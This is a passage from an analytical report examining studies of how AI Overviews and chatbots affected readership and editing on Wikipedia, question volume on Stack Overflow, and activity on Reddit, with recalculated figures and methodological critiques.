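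The 16.53% fall also seems too large for Overviews alone to explain. Only US users had Overviews in those months, so if the US supplied 40% of the traffic, US search visits would have had to fall by 41% to produce that figure. Outside audits found Overviews on only about 18% of Google searches. Even if none of those searches had led to a visit, US search visits would have fallen by about 18%, unless searches that lead to Wikipedia triggered Overviews far more often than others. Something else probably contributed to the gap between the two languages. School calendars may be one cause, since American schools close for the summer around June while Japanese pupils are in class until late July.

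### Why an earlier version said 15%

Articles about the study sometimes cite a loss of about 15%. That figure comes from a version dated April 2026, and the researchers have since changed nearly every part of the design.

| | April 2026 version | October 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | All pageviews | Visits from search engines |
| Comparison languages | Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Portuguese | German, French |
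| English articles | 52,262 that had been among the most viewed | About 500,000 |
| Period | October 2023 to August 2024 | December 2023 to December 2024 |
| Effect starts | March 22, 2024, when Google began a limited US test | May 2024, when all US users had Overviews |
| Main comparison | In numbers of views | In percentages |
| Estimated loss | About 15% | 5.45% and 4.82% |

The switch to percentages probably matters most. The April version includes average daily views per article, which anyone can use to redo the comparison both ways. The second row below combines the four other languages, weighted by number of articles.

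| | Before | After | Change in views | Change in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | −242 | −17% |
| Other four languages | 153 | 133 | −21 | −14% |

Subtracting the other languages' loss of 21 daily views from English's loss of 242 leaves 221, which is 15% of English's original 1,458. But an article with 153 views a day cannot lose 242, so this method attributes almost the whole English decline to AI Overviews. English kept 83.4% of its views and the other languages kept 86.5%, a ratio of 0.964, which implies a loss of about 4%. The same data therefore support 15% or 4%, depending on whether English would otherwise have lost the same number of views as the small editions or the same share.

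Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan counted views because a publisher's advertising income depends on total visits, and because taking logarithms can give misleading results when one group is far larger than the other. The October version uses a Poisson model, which avoids the problem with logarithms. It compares percentages but still gives popular articles more weight than obscure ones. Percentages are the better choice for a question about how readers' behaviour changed, so the 5% should replace the 15%.

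The April version also found the largest relative losses among articles on culture and much smaller ones in science and technology, roughly the reverse of Villa's pattern. If both are right, AI Overviews cannot explain most of the long decline in mathematics and science. People may be satisfied with an Overview when they want to know who directed a film, but go to a chatbot or a video to understand a proof.

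### What people click

The traffic studies infer behaviour from totals, but *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues at Pew, 2026) tracked individual people. Pew had recruited 900 US adults who agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI Overview.

| What people did next | With an AI Overview | Without one |
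|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a source cited in the Overview | 1% of visits | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% of visits | 16% of visits |

The paper appeared in 2026, but its main figures repeat those Pew published in 2025. They don't show that Overviews caused the difference. Google shows an Overview more often for long searches and for questions, and someone who asks a question may be less likely to click in any case. After the researchers adjusted for the length and form of the search and for each person's habits, the odds of a click were still about half as high with an Overview. They could not adjust for what the person wanted to know. They collected the search pages on April 10 and 11, up to six weeks after the searches, so the pages may differ from what people originally saw.

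If Overviews caused the whole difference, they would have cut US clicks on search results by about 8%, because 18% of searches would have lost nearly half their clicks. This is reasonably close to the Wikipedia study's range, which had an upper figure of 13% for US readers. The two studies cover different years, and the click study includes every kind of website.

Citations make up for little of the loss. Wikipedia accounted for 4.4% of the links in the Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected in 2026. If people click a cited source 1% of the times they see an Overview, and are equally likely to choose any link, Wikipedia would get four or five visits for every 10,000 Overviews seen.

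An experiment addresses cause more directly. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) describes a field experiment by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen, of the Indian School of Business and Carnegie Mellon University, in which AI Overviews cut clicks to publishers by 40%. People did not find the search results better or the information easier to find with the Overviews. The experiment is not specifically about Wikipedia, and Radsch works for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. But the result makes it less likely that the gap in the Pew data comes only from the kinds of questions people ask.

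### Google's objections

Google disputes most of this. After Pew published its figures in 2025, the company replied in a blog post that total clicks from search to websites had stayed about the same over the previous year. It said that click quality had improved, meaning fewer people went straight back to the results. It also said that the critical studies used flawed methods and isolated samples (summarised in EMARKETER's *Google denies that AI Overviews harm referral traffic, but data says otherwise*). Social Media Today noted that Google gave no specific data to support these claims.

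Wikipedia can lose readers even if the total number of clicks from Google to websites holds steady. If people search 10% more but click 9% less often per search, the total hardly changes. Clicks can also move from one site to another, and more searchers now seem to end up on Reddit. To answer the Wikipedia study, Google would have to publish its own count of clicks to Wikipedia from searches with and without Overviews.

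The lost visits may have been mostly brief, by people who wanted a single fact, such as a date, and would have left at once. An updated version of Agarwal and Sen's experiment tested this for websites in general. It found no measurable difference in how quickly people left a site, how long they stayed or how often they returned to the search page, according to Southern (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*. Wikipedia could still be an exception. According to the Foundation's own plan, many of its users come for one fact and leave, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan count visits without knowing how long they lasted.

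Google's objection about samples is stronger against the Pew study, which covers 900 Americans in one month and compares different searches. It is much weaker against a study of half a million articles, or against an experiment. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google has also disputed the Wikipedia study's use of referrals as its measure. Referrals are an incomplete measure of readership because they omit people who type in Wikipedia's address or use its app, but a search product should affect referrals first.

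A US judge who had ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in search refused, in September 2025, to make the company let publishers opt out of its AI products. The judge said that no publisher had testified and that there could be no remedy without evidence. Radsch argues that the experiment now provides that evidence, and that competition authorities examining Google's AI search in the EU, the UK, Brazil and India can use it. *Google looks to ease publisher concerns over the impact of AI Overviews* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Google was still trying to reassure publishers about their traffic in June 2026.

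### Earlier studies of ChatGPT

Before AI Overviews existed, researchers studied whether ChatGPT had affected Wikipedia. In *The Death of Wikipedia?* (2024), Reeves and colleagues compared pageviews, visitors, edits and editors in twelve language editions before and after ChatGPT's release. None of the four fell. Pageviews and visitor numbers rose, but they rose less in languages whose speakers could use ChatGPT than in those whose speakers could not. ChatGPT may therefore have slowed Wikipedia's growth. The comparison is rough, however, because the places without ChatGPT also differed in censorship, internet access and much else.

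*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu et al., 2025) instead used difference-in-differences to compare articles that resembled ChatGPT's output with articles that did not. Among newly created, popular articles, those that resembled ChatGPT's output lost more views after November 2022. An average over a whole edition could easily miss such a loss, which may be why the two studies seem to disagree.

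The result shows only that some articles did worse than others, not how many readers Wikipedia lost overall. New popular articles are often about something in the news, and interest in them fades at different speeds, which could produce part of the gap. Both studies also cover early versions of ChatGPT, which were much less capable than current chatbots, so they are weak evidence of the size of the effect today.

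Lyu and colleagues found that edits also fell more for the new, popular articles that overlapped with ChatGPT than for the dissimilar ones. With fewer readers, fewer people may have noticed something to correct, or some editors may have lost interest in writing what a chatbot could already produce.

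## Do fewer readers mean fewer Wikipedia editors?

Losing readers probably leaves Wikipedia with fewer editors in the long run, but nobody has measured this effect for readers lost to AI. The number of active editors on English Wikipedia fell by almost half between 2007 and 2014, long before ChatGPT, and has partly recovered since. The closest to direct evidence about AI is the extra fall in edits that Lyu and colleagues found on some popular new articles.

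### How readers become editors

A few of the people who correct a wrong date in a Wikipedia article go on to edit for years. Readers who get the same wrong date from an AI Overview have no edit button, so fewer of them may start editing. Losing readers could also discourage existing editors, many of whom write partly because other people will read their work. 404 Media quotes a Wikimedia Foundation warning that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers and donors.

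The Foundation's planning relies on the same idea. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, reports that the Foundation's product and technology department has based its four goals for the year on an "audience funnel", which it wants to broaden.

Very few pageviews lead to an edit. English Wikipedia gets roughly one edit for every 1,800 views. People made 51 million edits to it in 2025, not counting bots, according to Wikipedia's statistics page. It received about 249 million human pageviews a day over the past decade, based on the totals for all languages in *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026).

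At that average rate, losing 100 million search visits a month to AI Overviews would mean about 56,000 fewer edits a month, or 1.3% of the total. The immediate loss is probably smaller, because regular editors make a large share of the edits and don't need Google to find the site. The eventual loss could be larger, since a few of the missing visitors might have become regular editors.

### The blocking of Chinese Wikipedia

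The best evidence that editors care about their audience comes from mainland China, where the government blocked Wikipedia in October 2005. Contributors in Taiwan, Hong Kong and elsewhere could still edit the Chinese edition, but they suddenly lost much of their audience. *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute* (Zhang and Zhu, 2011) measured how these contributors reacted.

They reduced their contributions by 42.8% on average, although economic theory suggested that they might write more, because people in a small group have less reason to leave the work to others. Zhang and Zhu attribute the drop to social benefits, the satisfaction people get from contributing to a group, which grows with the group's size. The contributors who seemed to value these benefits most also cut back the most.

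The study is strong causal evidence because the contributors outside the mainland had no part in the decision to block the site. But the block removed fellow editors as well as readers, so an editor in Taipei lost people to argue with and people whose articles needed correcting. AI answers take away readers without cutting off any editors, so their effect is probably weaker. An editor today may not notice a 5% or 8% drop in an article's views.

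The Chinese result allows a rough estimate of how a loss of that size would affect contributions. After the block, contributions fell to 57.2% of their earlier level. Suppose the block removed half of the audience, and equal percentage losses of audience always have the same percentage effect on contributions. Since 0.572 is about 0.5^0.81, an 8% loss of readers would leave 0.92^0.81 of contributions, a fall of about 6.5%. If the block removed four-fifths of the audience, the fall would be about 3%. Both estimates assume that the loss of readers caused the whole drop in contributions, so they are more likely too high than too low.

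Zhang and Zhu studied people who were already contributing, so their result shows nothing about how many readers become editors in the first place.

### Would the losses feed on themselves?

In the worst case, fewer readers lead to fewer editors, the articles get worse, and more readers leave. In *Death by AI*, Wagner and Jiang (2025) predict such a cycle. They argue that "readership creates authorship", and that contributors will also hold back because AI competes with them and seems to make their work less necessary. They say it is inevitable that Wikipedia will then depend on still more AI activity and that its content will go stale.

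Their model links views and contributions to Wikipedia's value and to search trends. Reeves and colleagues report that the model showed a significant relationship between readership and the number of contributors. This is weaker evidence of causation than the Chinese block, because the same event can attract both readers and editors. After the London bombings of July 7, 2005, for example, users edited the article about them 2,857 times in 24 hours, according to Seets and colleagues. Good articles also attract readers, so editors affect readership too.

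Even if losing readers reduces contributions and losing contributions drives away readers, Wikipedia would not necessarily collapse. Suppose that a 10% loss of readers reduces contributions by 5%, and a 10% loss of contributions reduces readership by 5%. If AI takes 8% of readers, contributions fall by 4%, which drives away another 2% of readers. The next round drives away only 0.5%, and the total loss of readers settles at about 10.7%. The decline would run out of control only if each round of losses were at least as large as the one before. Nobody has yet shown that Wikipedia is near that point.

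Wagner and Jiang's worry about competition is separate from the loss of readers. An editor who thinks a chatbot has made encyclopedia articles pointless might stop writing even if Wikipedia kept every reader.

### Editor numbers since 2007

Wikimedia usually counts someone as an active editor if they make at least five edits in a month. The 2007 and 2009 figures below come from ITPro's *Wikipedia says editor numbers are 'stable'*, and the 2014 figure comes from Foundation data. The 2026 figure comes from Wikipedia's statistics page, which uses a slightly stricter threshold of more than five edits.

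| Date | Active editors on English Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| March 2007, the peak | 54,510 |
| Late 2009 | About 40,000 |
| Start of 2014 | About 30,000 |
| Spring 2026 | 37,167 |

On this measure, all of the net decline came before AI chatbots. AI may still have kept the number lower than it would otherwise have been, but a table like this cannot show whether it did.

Wikipedia's audience was still growing during the early decline in editors, so a loss of readers does not explain it. Strict quality control drove away newcomers, while experienced editors left for other reasons. *When expertise gone missing* (Das, Guda and colleagues, 2021) looked at prolific editors who had stopped editing. Most gave no explanation, but some complained on their user pages of disagreements and bureaucracy. One objected to what they saw as advertising on Wikipedia.

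The number of administrators has continued to fall. English Wikipedia had 1,181 in March 2019, by Vaseva and Müller-Birn's count. An April 2024 copy of Wikipedia's statistics page lists 861, and the May 2026 version lists 810. The loss averaged about 60 a year before April 2024 and 25 a year afterward, so the decline slowed after chatbots became popular. The count also drops when inactive administrators lose their powers, so it is only a rough guide to how many people are doing the work.

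### Are newcomers still arriving?

If lost readers reduce recruitment, the number of newcomers should fall first. Henner (2026), a former chair of the Foundation's board, writes that new registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, a drop of 36%. Pageviews fell by only 9% over the same period. If registrations had followed pageviews, they would have fallen by 9% too, so most of the drop must have another cause. Henner compares only two years, so the figures can't show whether the decline sped up after 2022.

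Edits rose by 37% while registrations fell. Editing can therefore increase even as fewer newcomers join, at least for a while, if established editors or bots do more.

Foundation analysts found more new active editors in the summer of 2025 than a year earlier, with increases of 2,113 in July and 849 in August. But this growth came from Wikidata and from Wikimedia Commons, the shared library of images and other media. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate Contributor metrics growth in Wikidata (and Commons)*, the July increase was 1,204 on Wikidata and 921 on Commons, which together slightly exceeds the overall increase. In August the two increases combined were 1,272, about 420 more than the overall increase. Unless many people were active on both, recruitment elsewhere, including Wikipedia, was about the same as a year earlier in July and lower in August.

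English Wikipedia's official count of users who had done something on the site in the previous 30 days rose from about 123,000 in April 2024 to 276,077 in May 2026, most likely because the software changed what it counts. Wikipedia now gives temporary accounts to people who edit without registering, and Wikimedia Phabricator records that an analyst added a note about these accounts to the official editor statistics in November 2025. Seets and colleagues' figure of more than 600,000 active users across all languages dates from December 2025 and probably includes temporary accounts. Some may also be among the 37,167 active editors in the table above.

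Total edits depend less on how Wikipedia counts people. English Wikipedia reached one billion edits in January 2021, 1.22 billion by April 2024 and 1.35 billion by May 2026. Edits averaged about 68 million a year in the first period and 62 million in the second, a drop of roughly 8%. The totals include bots, and the first period includes part of the pandemic, when many people had more time to edit. AI may have modestly reduced editing, but these totals aren't enough to show that it did.

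### Who does the work now?

Counts of editors and edits do not show how volunteers divide the work. Reeves and colleagues examined this on English Wikipedia for the period from January 2001 to July 2025, comparing articles with four other types of page: article talk pages, editors' personal talk pages, policy and project pages, and the talk pages where editors discuss policy. The policy and project pages also include Requests for Comment and pages for groups of editors who look after particular subjects.

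The paper's data have a serious problem. Reeves and colleagues give a total of 18.24 billion edits, about 14 times the 1.35 billion that Wikipedia's statistics page lists for English Wikipedia as of May 2026. The page puts the total for all Wikimedia projects together at 8.1 billion.

The error also affects the reported share of edits made by people without accounts. The researchers removed 233 million of these edits and describe them as 1.28% of the total, but if the 233 million is correct, the true share is about 18%. Leaving them out matters here because readers may well make their first edit without an account.

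The paper's long-term percentages are also unreliable. It reports that monthly article edits have fallen by 55% from their peak, but that figure is the fall in the logarithm of the count. A 55% fall in the logarithm of five million edits would leave about 1,000 edits a month, whereas people still make about four million a month across all types of page. The paper and the official counts both show a decline in editor numbers, but the paper's percentages are not a reliable measure of its size.

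The next table shows the share of active editors who worked on each type of page. These shares are more reliable than the counts, because an error that inflated every count by the same factor would cancel out.

| Type of page | At its peak | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Article talk pages | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Editors' personal talk pages | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| Policy and project pages | 9.7% | 3.5% |
| Policy discussion | 7% | 0.8% |

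Editors still discuss individual articles about as much as they used to, but far fewer discuss the rules. In April 2024, 123,000 registered users were active, and 0.8% of them is about 1,000 people.

The most active 1% of editors now make a larger share of the edits on every type of page except policy and project pages. Editors have also become more specialised. In November 2024, an editor who had just changed one type of page had an 89% chance of making their next edit on the same type, the highest figure on record, although this measure fluctuates a lot. Reeves and colleagues worry that the system could be vulnerable if a few of these editors leave or burn out. The risk to volunteer checking can therefore grow even while the total number of editors holds steady.

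### What changed after ChatGPT?

Reeves and colleagues then used difference-in-differences to compare the four other page types with articles before and after ChatGPT's release. Each figure below is a change relative to articles, and a dash means they reported no significant change.

| Type of page | Edits | Editors | New editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article talk pages | +10.8% | −8.0% | +43.5% |
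| Editors' personal talk pages | – | – | +52.9% |
| Policy and project pages | −22% | −12.9% | −19.6% |
| Policy discussion | −25% | −21.1% | – |

They found no lasting change in the trend of any of these counts. They were surprised that policy work fell, since AI had just become a new subject for editors to make rules about.

These results cannot show whether people edited articles less after ChatGPT was released, because articles are the comparison group. Suppose article edits fell by 10% and policy edits by 30%. Policy edits would be at 0.70 ÷ 0.90, or 78%, of the level expected from articles, a relative fall of 22%. The relative fall would also be 22% if article edits had risen by 10% and policy edits had fallen by 14%. Reeves and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

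The design may also make an old trend look like a sudden change. The published formula gives every type of page the same underlying trend, although policy work had been shrinking faster than article editing for years. Suppose article edits are constant while policy edits fall from 100 to 95 to 90 in the three years before a certain date, then to 85 and 80 in the two years after it. The average number of policy edits drops from 95 to 82.5, or 13%, even though nothing happened on that date.

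The results for newcomers fit this explanation. Their numbers had been falling faster on articles than on other pages, so the old trends would have produced a relative increase on talk pages after 2022 anyway. Newcomers had also started using article talk pages more in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. The 22% and 25% falls are therefore poor evidence of a shock from AI, and the lack of any change in trend is more informative.

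*The Death of Wikipedia?* found no fall in edits or editors. Reeves and colleagues noted that an effect could be hard to see, because editors respond to one another's changes and each edit can lead to more. Bots also make many of the edits, regardless of how many people are reading.

### How long would the effect take?

Losing readers could have a quick effect if it discourages existing editors, as it did in the Chinese case. If it instead reduces the number of new editors, the effect would take years, because the existing editors are still there and the total falls only as more people leave than join.

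Suppose the number of editors is stable, a fraction q of them leave each year, and recruitment then drops by 8% and stays there. After t years, the number of editors will have fallen by:

8% × (1 − (1 − q)^t)

The real departure rates are uncertain, so the table uses a high rate, which might fit casual editors, and a low rate, which might fit committed editors who do much of the checking.

| Years after recruitment drops | If 50% leave each year | If 10% leave each year |
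|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.0% | −0.8% |
| 3 | −7.0% | −2.2% |
| 5 | −7.8% | −3.3% |
| 10 | −8.0% | −5.2% |

The 8% is the fall in human pageviews that the Foundation reported, and applying it to recruitment assumes that the two fall in proportion. The loss of recruits could be smaller if the missing readers mostly wanted a quick fact, or larger if AI also discourages people who still visit from editing. Newcomers also need time to learn the rules before they can patrol edits or become administrators, so a loss of recruits would take longer still to affect volunteer checking.

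US users have had AI Overviews for about two and a half years. With 10% of committed editors leaving each year, their number would so far have fallen by less than 2%, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. Wikipedia could therefore already be losing recruits without a noticeable drop in the count of active editors. The loss should appear earlier in the number of people making their first edits, if the Foundation can separate them from the new temporary accounts.

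## Why did Stack Overflow empty while Reddit did not?

In March 2014, programmers asked 207,000 questions on Stack Overflow. In July 2026 they asked 1,304, according to Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), a Chinese news article that takes its figures from Stack Overflow's public database. *The Ghost Town Graph* (Hermes, 2026), a personal blog post from late October, puts the monthly count below 1,000. Reddit has had no comparable fall. AI probably caused much of Stack Overflow's collapse, because a chatbot can replace the questions and answers that make up nearly the whole site. People also go to Reddit for discussion and other people's experiences, which are harder to replace, but that explains only part of the difference.

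### The first six months

*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) provided the first strong evidence. It compared Stack Overflow with four question-and-answer sites whose users had less reason or less opportunity to switch to ChatGPT. Two of these, the Russian-language Stack Overflow and China's Segmentfault, serve programmers in countries where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. The other two cover university and research mathematics, which the free ChatGPT of early 2023 handled poorly.

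Their difference-in-differences model, like the one for Wikipedia's search visits, compares percentage changes. The 2023 preprint estimated that Stack Overflow's weekly posts (questions and answers together) fell about 16% relative to the other sites. The published version, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), estimated a 15% fall (β = −0.163; 1 − e^−0.163 ≈ 0.15). Both figures are averages over the six months after ChatGPT's release. Weekly estimates in both versions show the loss growing to about 25% by the end of April 2023, as more people started using ChatGPT.

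The researchers consider 25% a minimum, because some people in Russia and China reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location. But the estimate could also be too high. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, point out that the comparison attributes to ChatGPT anything else that happened only to Stack Overflow in those months. The average loss for questions alone is 10% and only weakly significant.

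AI is the most likely cause of Stack Overflow's decline, because posts fell more for programming languages with more public code on GitHub, where programmers share their projects. Chatbots had more examples of these languages to learn from. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, similarly found that questions about Python fell sharply, while those about Amazon's cloud services, which often depend on a particular company's setup, changed relatively little. They also estimate that Stack Overflow lost about a million visitors a day, or 12%.

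### The decline before ChatGPT

Stack Overflow was already shrinking, with weekly posts falling from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. Huxiu blames strict moderation, under which nearly half of newcomers' questions were closed or downvoted from 2014 on.

Experts had also become scarcer on Ethereum Stack Exchange, a smaller sister site for people who program the Ethereum blockchain. Users with a reputation score of at least 10,000 wrote 53.5% of its accepted answers in 2020 but only 10.9% in 2022, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). ChatGPT cannot have caused that drop, because it was not released until the end of November 2022. But the number of questions then fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the typical wait for a first answer rose from about three hours to thirteen.

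Stack Overflow's decline before ChatGPT explains only a small part of how empty the site is now. Weekly posts were falling by roughly 7,000 a year. At that rate, the site would have received about 35,000 posts a week in July 2026. Instead, it received 1,304 questions in the whole month.

AI may not account for the entire gap. When fewer people answer questions, users have less reason to ask them, so a site can keep shrinking after the original cause has passed. Researchers can no longer separate these effects with the 2023 method, which needs unaffected sites for comparison. Good chatbots soon became available in Russia and China, and chatbots also improved at mathematics, so no such sites remain. AI use also kept growing, from 44% of surveyed developers in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

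### Were the lost questions worth having?

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tested whether chatbots had drawn away only the bad questions, which might have left Stack Overflow better off. They measured quality by readers' votes in the five weeks after each post appeared. The share of questions with more downvotes than upvotes did not fall after ChatGPT's release, and the votes on answers hardly changed. Duplicates make up only about 3% of posts, so losing them could not explain the decline either.

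Votes show whether readers like a question, but readers may like a very easy one. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured difficulty instead in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*. They sampled 30 Python questions a day from November 2020 to November 2025, 54,600 in all, and had a language model classify each as basic, intermediate or advanced. They also estimated that by the end of this period, the number of questions across 30 programming languages was about 80% below its earlier trend.

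The last two columns of the table combine these results to show what would have happened to 100 questions if Python had followed the 80% fall.

| Difficulty | Share before ChatGPT | Share three years after | Questions expected on the old trend | Questions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33% | 7% | 33 | 1 |
| Intermediate | 53% | 35% | 53 | 7 |
| Advanced | 15% | 54% | 15 | 11 |

Easy questions almost vanished from Stack Overflow. The number of advanced questions also fell, by roughly a quarter relative to the trend, even though their share of the total more than tripled (the published shares do not add up to exactly 100%). The true fall was probably larger, since Python lost more questions than most languages.

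The classification by difficulty is uncertain. Four people read 324 questions and all chose the same category for only 124 of them. Han and colleagues checked their language model against those 124, so its accuracy on the other 200 is unknown. A separate measure, the complexity of the code in the questions, rose by only about 5% relative to its trend.

The paper also concludes that the loss of easy questions was almost entirely in topics with many earlier posts, which chatbots could have learned from. The evidence for this is weak. The share of basic questions fell faster than before on both common topics (by 0.13 percentage points a week) and rare ones (by 0.11 points a week). Only the change on common topics was statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size, and the other may have missed significance because rare topics have so few questions. The comparison between whole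 languages is more convincing, because those with more earlier questions did lose more.

Some people argue that losing the easy questions did no harm, because a chatbot answers them faster and more politely. This is often true for the person asking, and a thousandth question about how to sort a list adds little to an archive that already has a good answer. Burtch and colleagues also found that questions became more complex after ChatGPT's release, as measured by how many long words they contained.

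But an easy question about a new tool may have no public answer yet. Easy questions also brought in newcomers, some of whom stayed and later answered other people's questions. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study of seven Stack Exchange sites by researchers at Beijing Normal University. On the sites whose subjects AI handles best, the share of newcomers still active a year after arriving fell by nearly half after ChatGPT's release. The most committed regulars barely changed their behaviour.

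### Who left first?

Burtch and colleagues also found that newer users left first. After ChatGPT's release, the average age of accounts posting questions rose compared with the same months a year earlier. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues seem to contradict this, because they found the smallest decline among first-time posters.

| Earlier posts by the author | Change in posts relative to the comparison sites |
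|---|---|
| None | −8% |
| 1–10 | −22% |
| 11–100 | −22% |
| More than 100 | −15% |

The two results are partly compatible, and neither supports the idea that only beginners left. Someone with three earlier posts may have joined only a month ago, and their departure would raise the average account age while counting as a loss among people with 1–10 posts. The studies also cover different posts, since Burtch and colleagues looked at the accounts behind questions, while the table also includes answers.

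Answers fell faster than questions. Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2024), in *ChatGPT vs LLaMA*, counted 674,425 questions in the five months before ChatGPT's release and 578,115 in the five months after, a drop of 14%, while answers dropped by 22%. The share of questions with no answer rose from 37% to 43%. This is a simple before-and-after comparison, and the two periods cover different seasons, but it suggests that the site was losing volunteers' help as well as people who needed it.

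Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, grouped people by what they had done in the year before ChatGPT and tracked how their activity changed. Those who had mostly answered questions later answered fewer. Those who had mostly asked questions later asked fewer and answered more, but askers accepted a smaller share of their answers than before. Their answers also became more similar to those written by GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, which suggests that some were using it to write them.

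Part of this change would have happened without ChatGPT. Someone who asks nine questions and answers one in a single year counts as a habitual asker, but may just have had an unusual year. As a group, such people tend to have a more even mix of questions and answers the next year.

A more recent University of Auckland study suggests that experts are leaving too. It tracked 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). This conflicts with the Beijing study, in which regulars held steady, though the two studies may cover different sites and months and define committed users differently. Experts who answer questions need people to ask them, so if beginners leave first, experts could follow.

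### Did people stop asking on Reddit?

Burtch and colleagues repeated their analysis on subreddits about the same programming topics and found no decline. They attribute this to "social fabric", the personal ties that they think Reddit's programming forums offer in addition to answers. But their data end in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release.

Ibrahim and Zaki tested a wider range of topics by comparing 26 subreddits where people ask for practical information, such as r/techsupport and r/legaladvice, with 90 hobby subreddits such as r/knitting. From the winter and spring before ChatGPT's release to the same months a year later, posts in the advice group rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby group. The increase is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the result rules out a relative fall of more than 3.4%.

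They then ran the same comparison at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. A perfect method would have found no effect at any of them. For the advice subreddits, the results averaged about zero but ranged from a fall of 12% to a rise of 10%. Even if an unrelated rise of 10% had hidden ChatGPT's effect, the true effect would have been a fall of only about 4%. A loss like Stack Overflow's is therefore very unlikely.

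The earlier dates also explain an apparent loss elsewhere on Reddit. Posts in six subreddits for casual curiosity, including r/explainlikeimfive, fell by 18% relative to the hobby group after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been falling by 18% a year for at least five years.

AI-written posts could hide a loss of human ones. The researchers used software that estimates how machine-like a text is, and found that the AI-written share of posts rose by only 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice group than in the hobby group. A gap of about 5 points would have been needed to hide even the 8% decline that an earlier study reported for Reddit. The evidence on comments is weaker, because the software could hardly distinguish comments by some newer models from human ones.

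### Did Google's AI answers help Reddit?

Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) conclude in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* that Google's AI Overviews brought people to Reddit. Google does not let Overviews cite adult communities, although its ordinary results can link to them, so they compared 34,329 adult communities with 70,683 general ones. They treated August 15, 2024, when Google extended Overviews to six more countries, as the start of the effect.

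They estimate that Overviews raised daily comments in the general communities by 12.0% and the number of people commenting by 12.4%, but they found no clear change in new posts.

| Average per community per day | January to mid-August 2024 | Mid-August 2024 to July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, general | 105.4 | 114.5 | +8.7% |
| Comments, adult | 32.3 | 28.8 | −10.7% |
| Commenters, general | 53.6 | 60.0 | +11.9% |
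| Commenters, adult | 13.0 | 12.7 | −2.2% |

General communities gained 9.2 comments a day and adult ones lost 3.4, a difference of 12.6, which is 12.0% of 105.4. More than a quarter of the estimated effect therefore comes from the decline in adult communities, which Overviews could not cite at any point. The comparison assumes that general communities would otherwise have lost 3.4 comments a day too. Assuming the same percentage loss as in adult communities would instead raise the estimated gain to 22%.

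Adult communities have advantages as a comparison group. They use the same site and software as general communities, and about 98% of the people who post in them do not post in general communities, which means few people could have moved between the two. US age-verification laws for adult websites do not seem to explain the decline, because adult material makes up too small a share of Reddit's content for the laws to cover it.

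But many adult communities exist mainly to share pictures, so they are a poor guide to how discussion of politics, money or relationships would have changed without Overviews. The US presidential election of November 2024 also gave people in general communities much more to argue about, and comments there peaked in February 2025. Dropping that month lowers the estimate only to 11.2%, but the election could have affected many other months. Ibrahim and Zaki found that different kinds of Reddit community diverged by 10% or more in a year with no new product to explain it, so a gap of 12% is not unusual.

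From January to April 2024, before Google launched Overviews, the general communities were losing commenters relative to the adult ones. If that trend had continued, the true gain in commenters would be larger than the estimate. But the estimate for comments stops being statistically significant if later drift could be more than 30% as large as the largest monthly change before the launch. That margin is narrower than in the study of Wikipedia's search visits. The Reddit study is reasonable evidence that Overviews did not draw activity away from the site, but the 12% gain is much less certain.

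Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the kind of content. A summary can settle a factual question, but someone who wants to know what living in Paris is like may still open the discussion. They used a language model to divide the communities into those that mainly offer facts and those that offer experience. The effect was 7.7 extra comments a day in the factual communities and 17.6 in the experience-based ones.

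This is weaker support than it seems. The model classed a community as experience-based if its posts would lose much of their value without the comments. Such communities probably have more comments to begin with, so the same percentage gain would add more comments there than in other communities.

By November 2025 the gain was no longer distinguishable from zero. That August, Google had launched AI Mode worldwide, letting people ask follow-up questions on the search page. The researchers think it replaced some of the discussion people had gone to Reddit for. A temporary surge of interest in Reddit could have faded at the same time, but personal experience may only partly protect Reddit from better AI products.

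### What a private answer leaves behind

Suppose a programmer in 2020 has code that sometimes shows the wrong date, and posts it on Stack Overflow. A stranger suggests a fix. Someone else points out that the fix fails when the clocks change, and the stranger corrects it. Thousands of people with the same problem later find the corrected version through Google.

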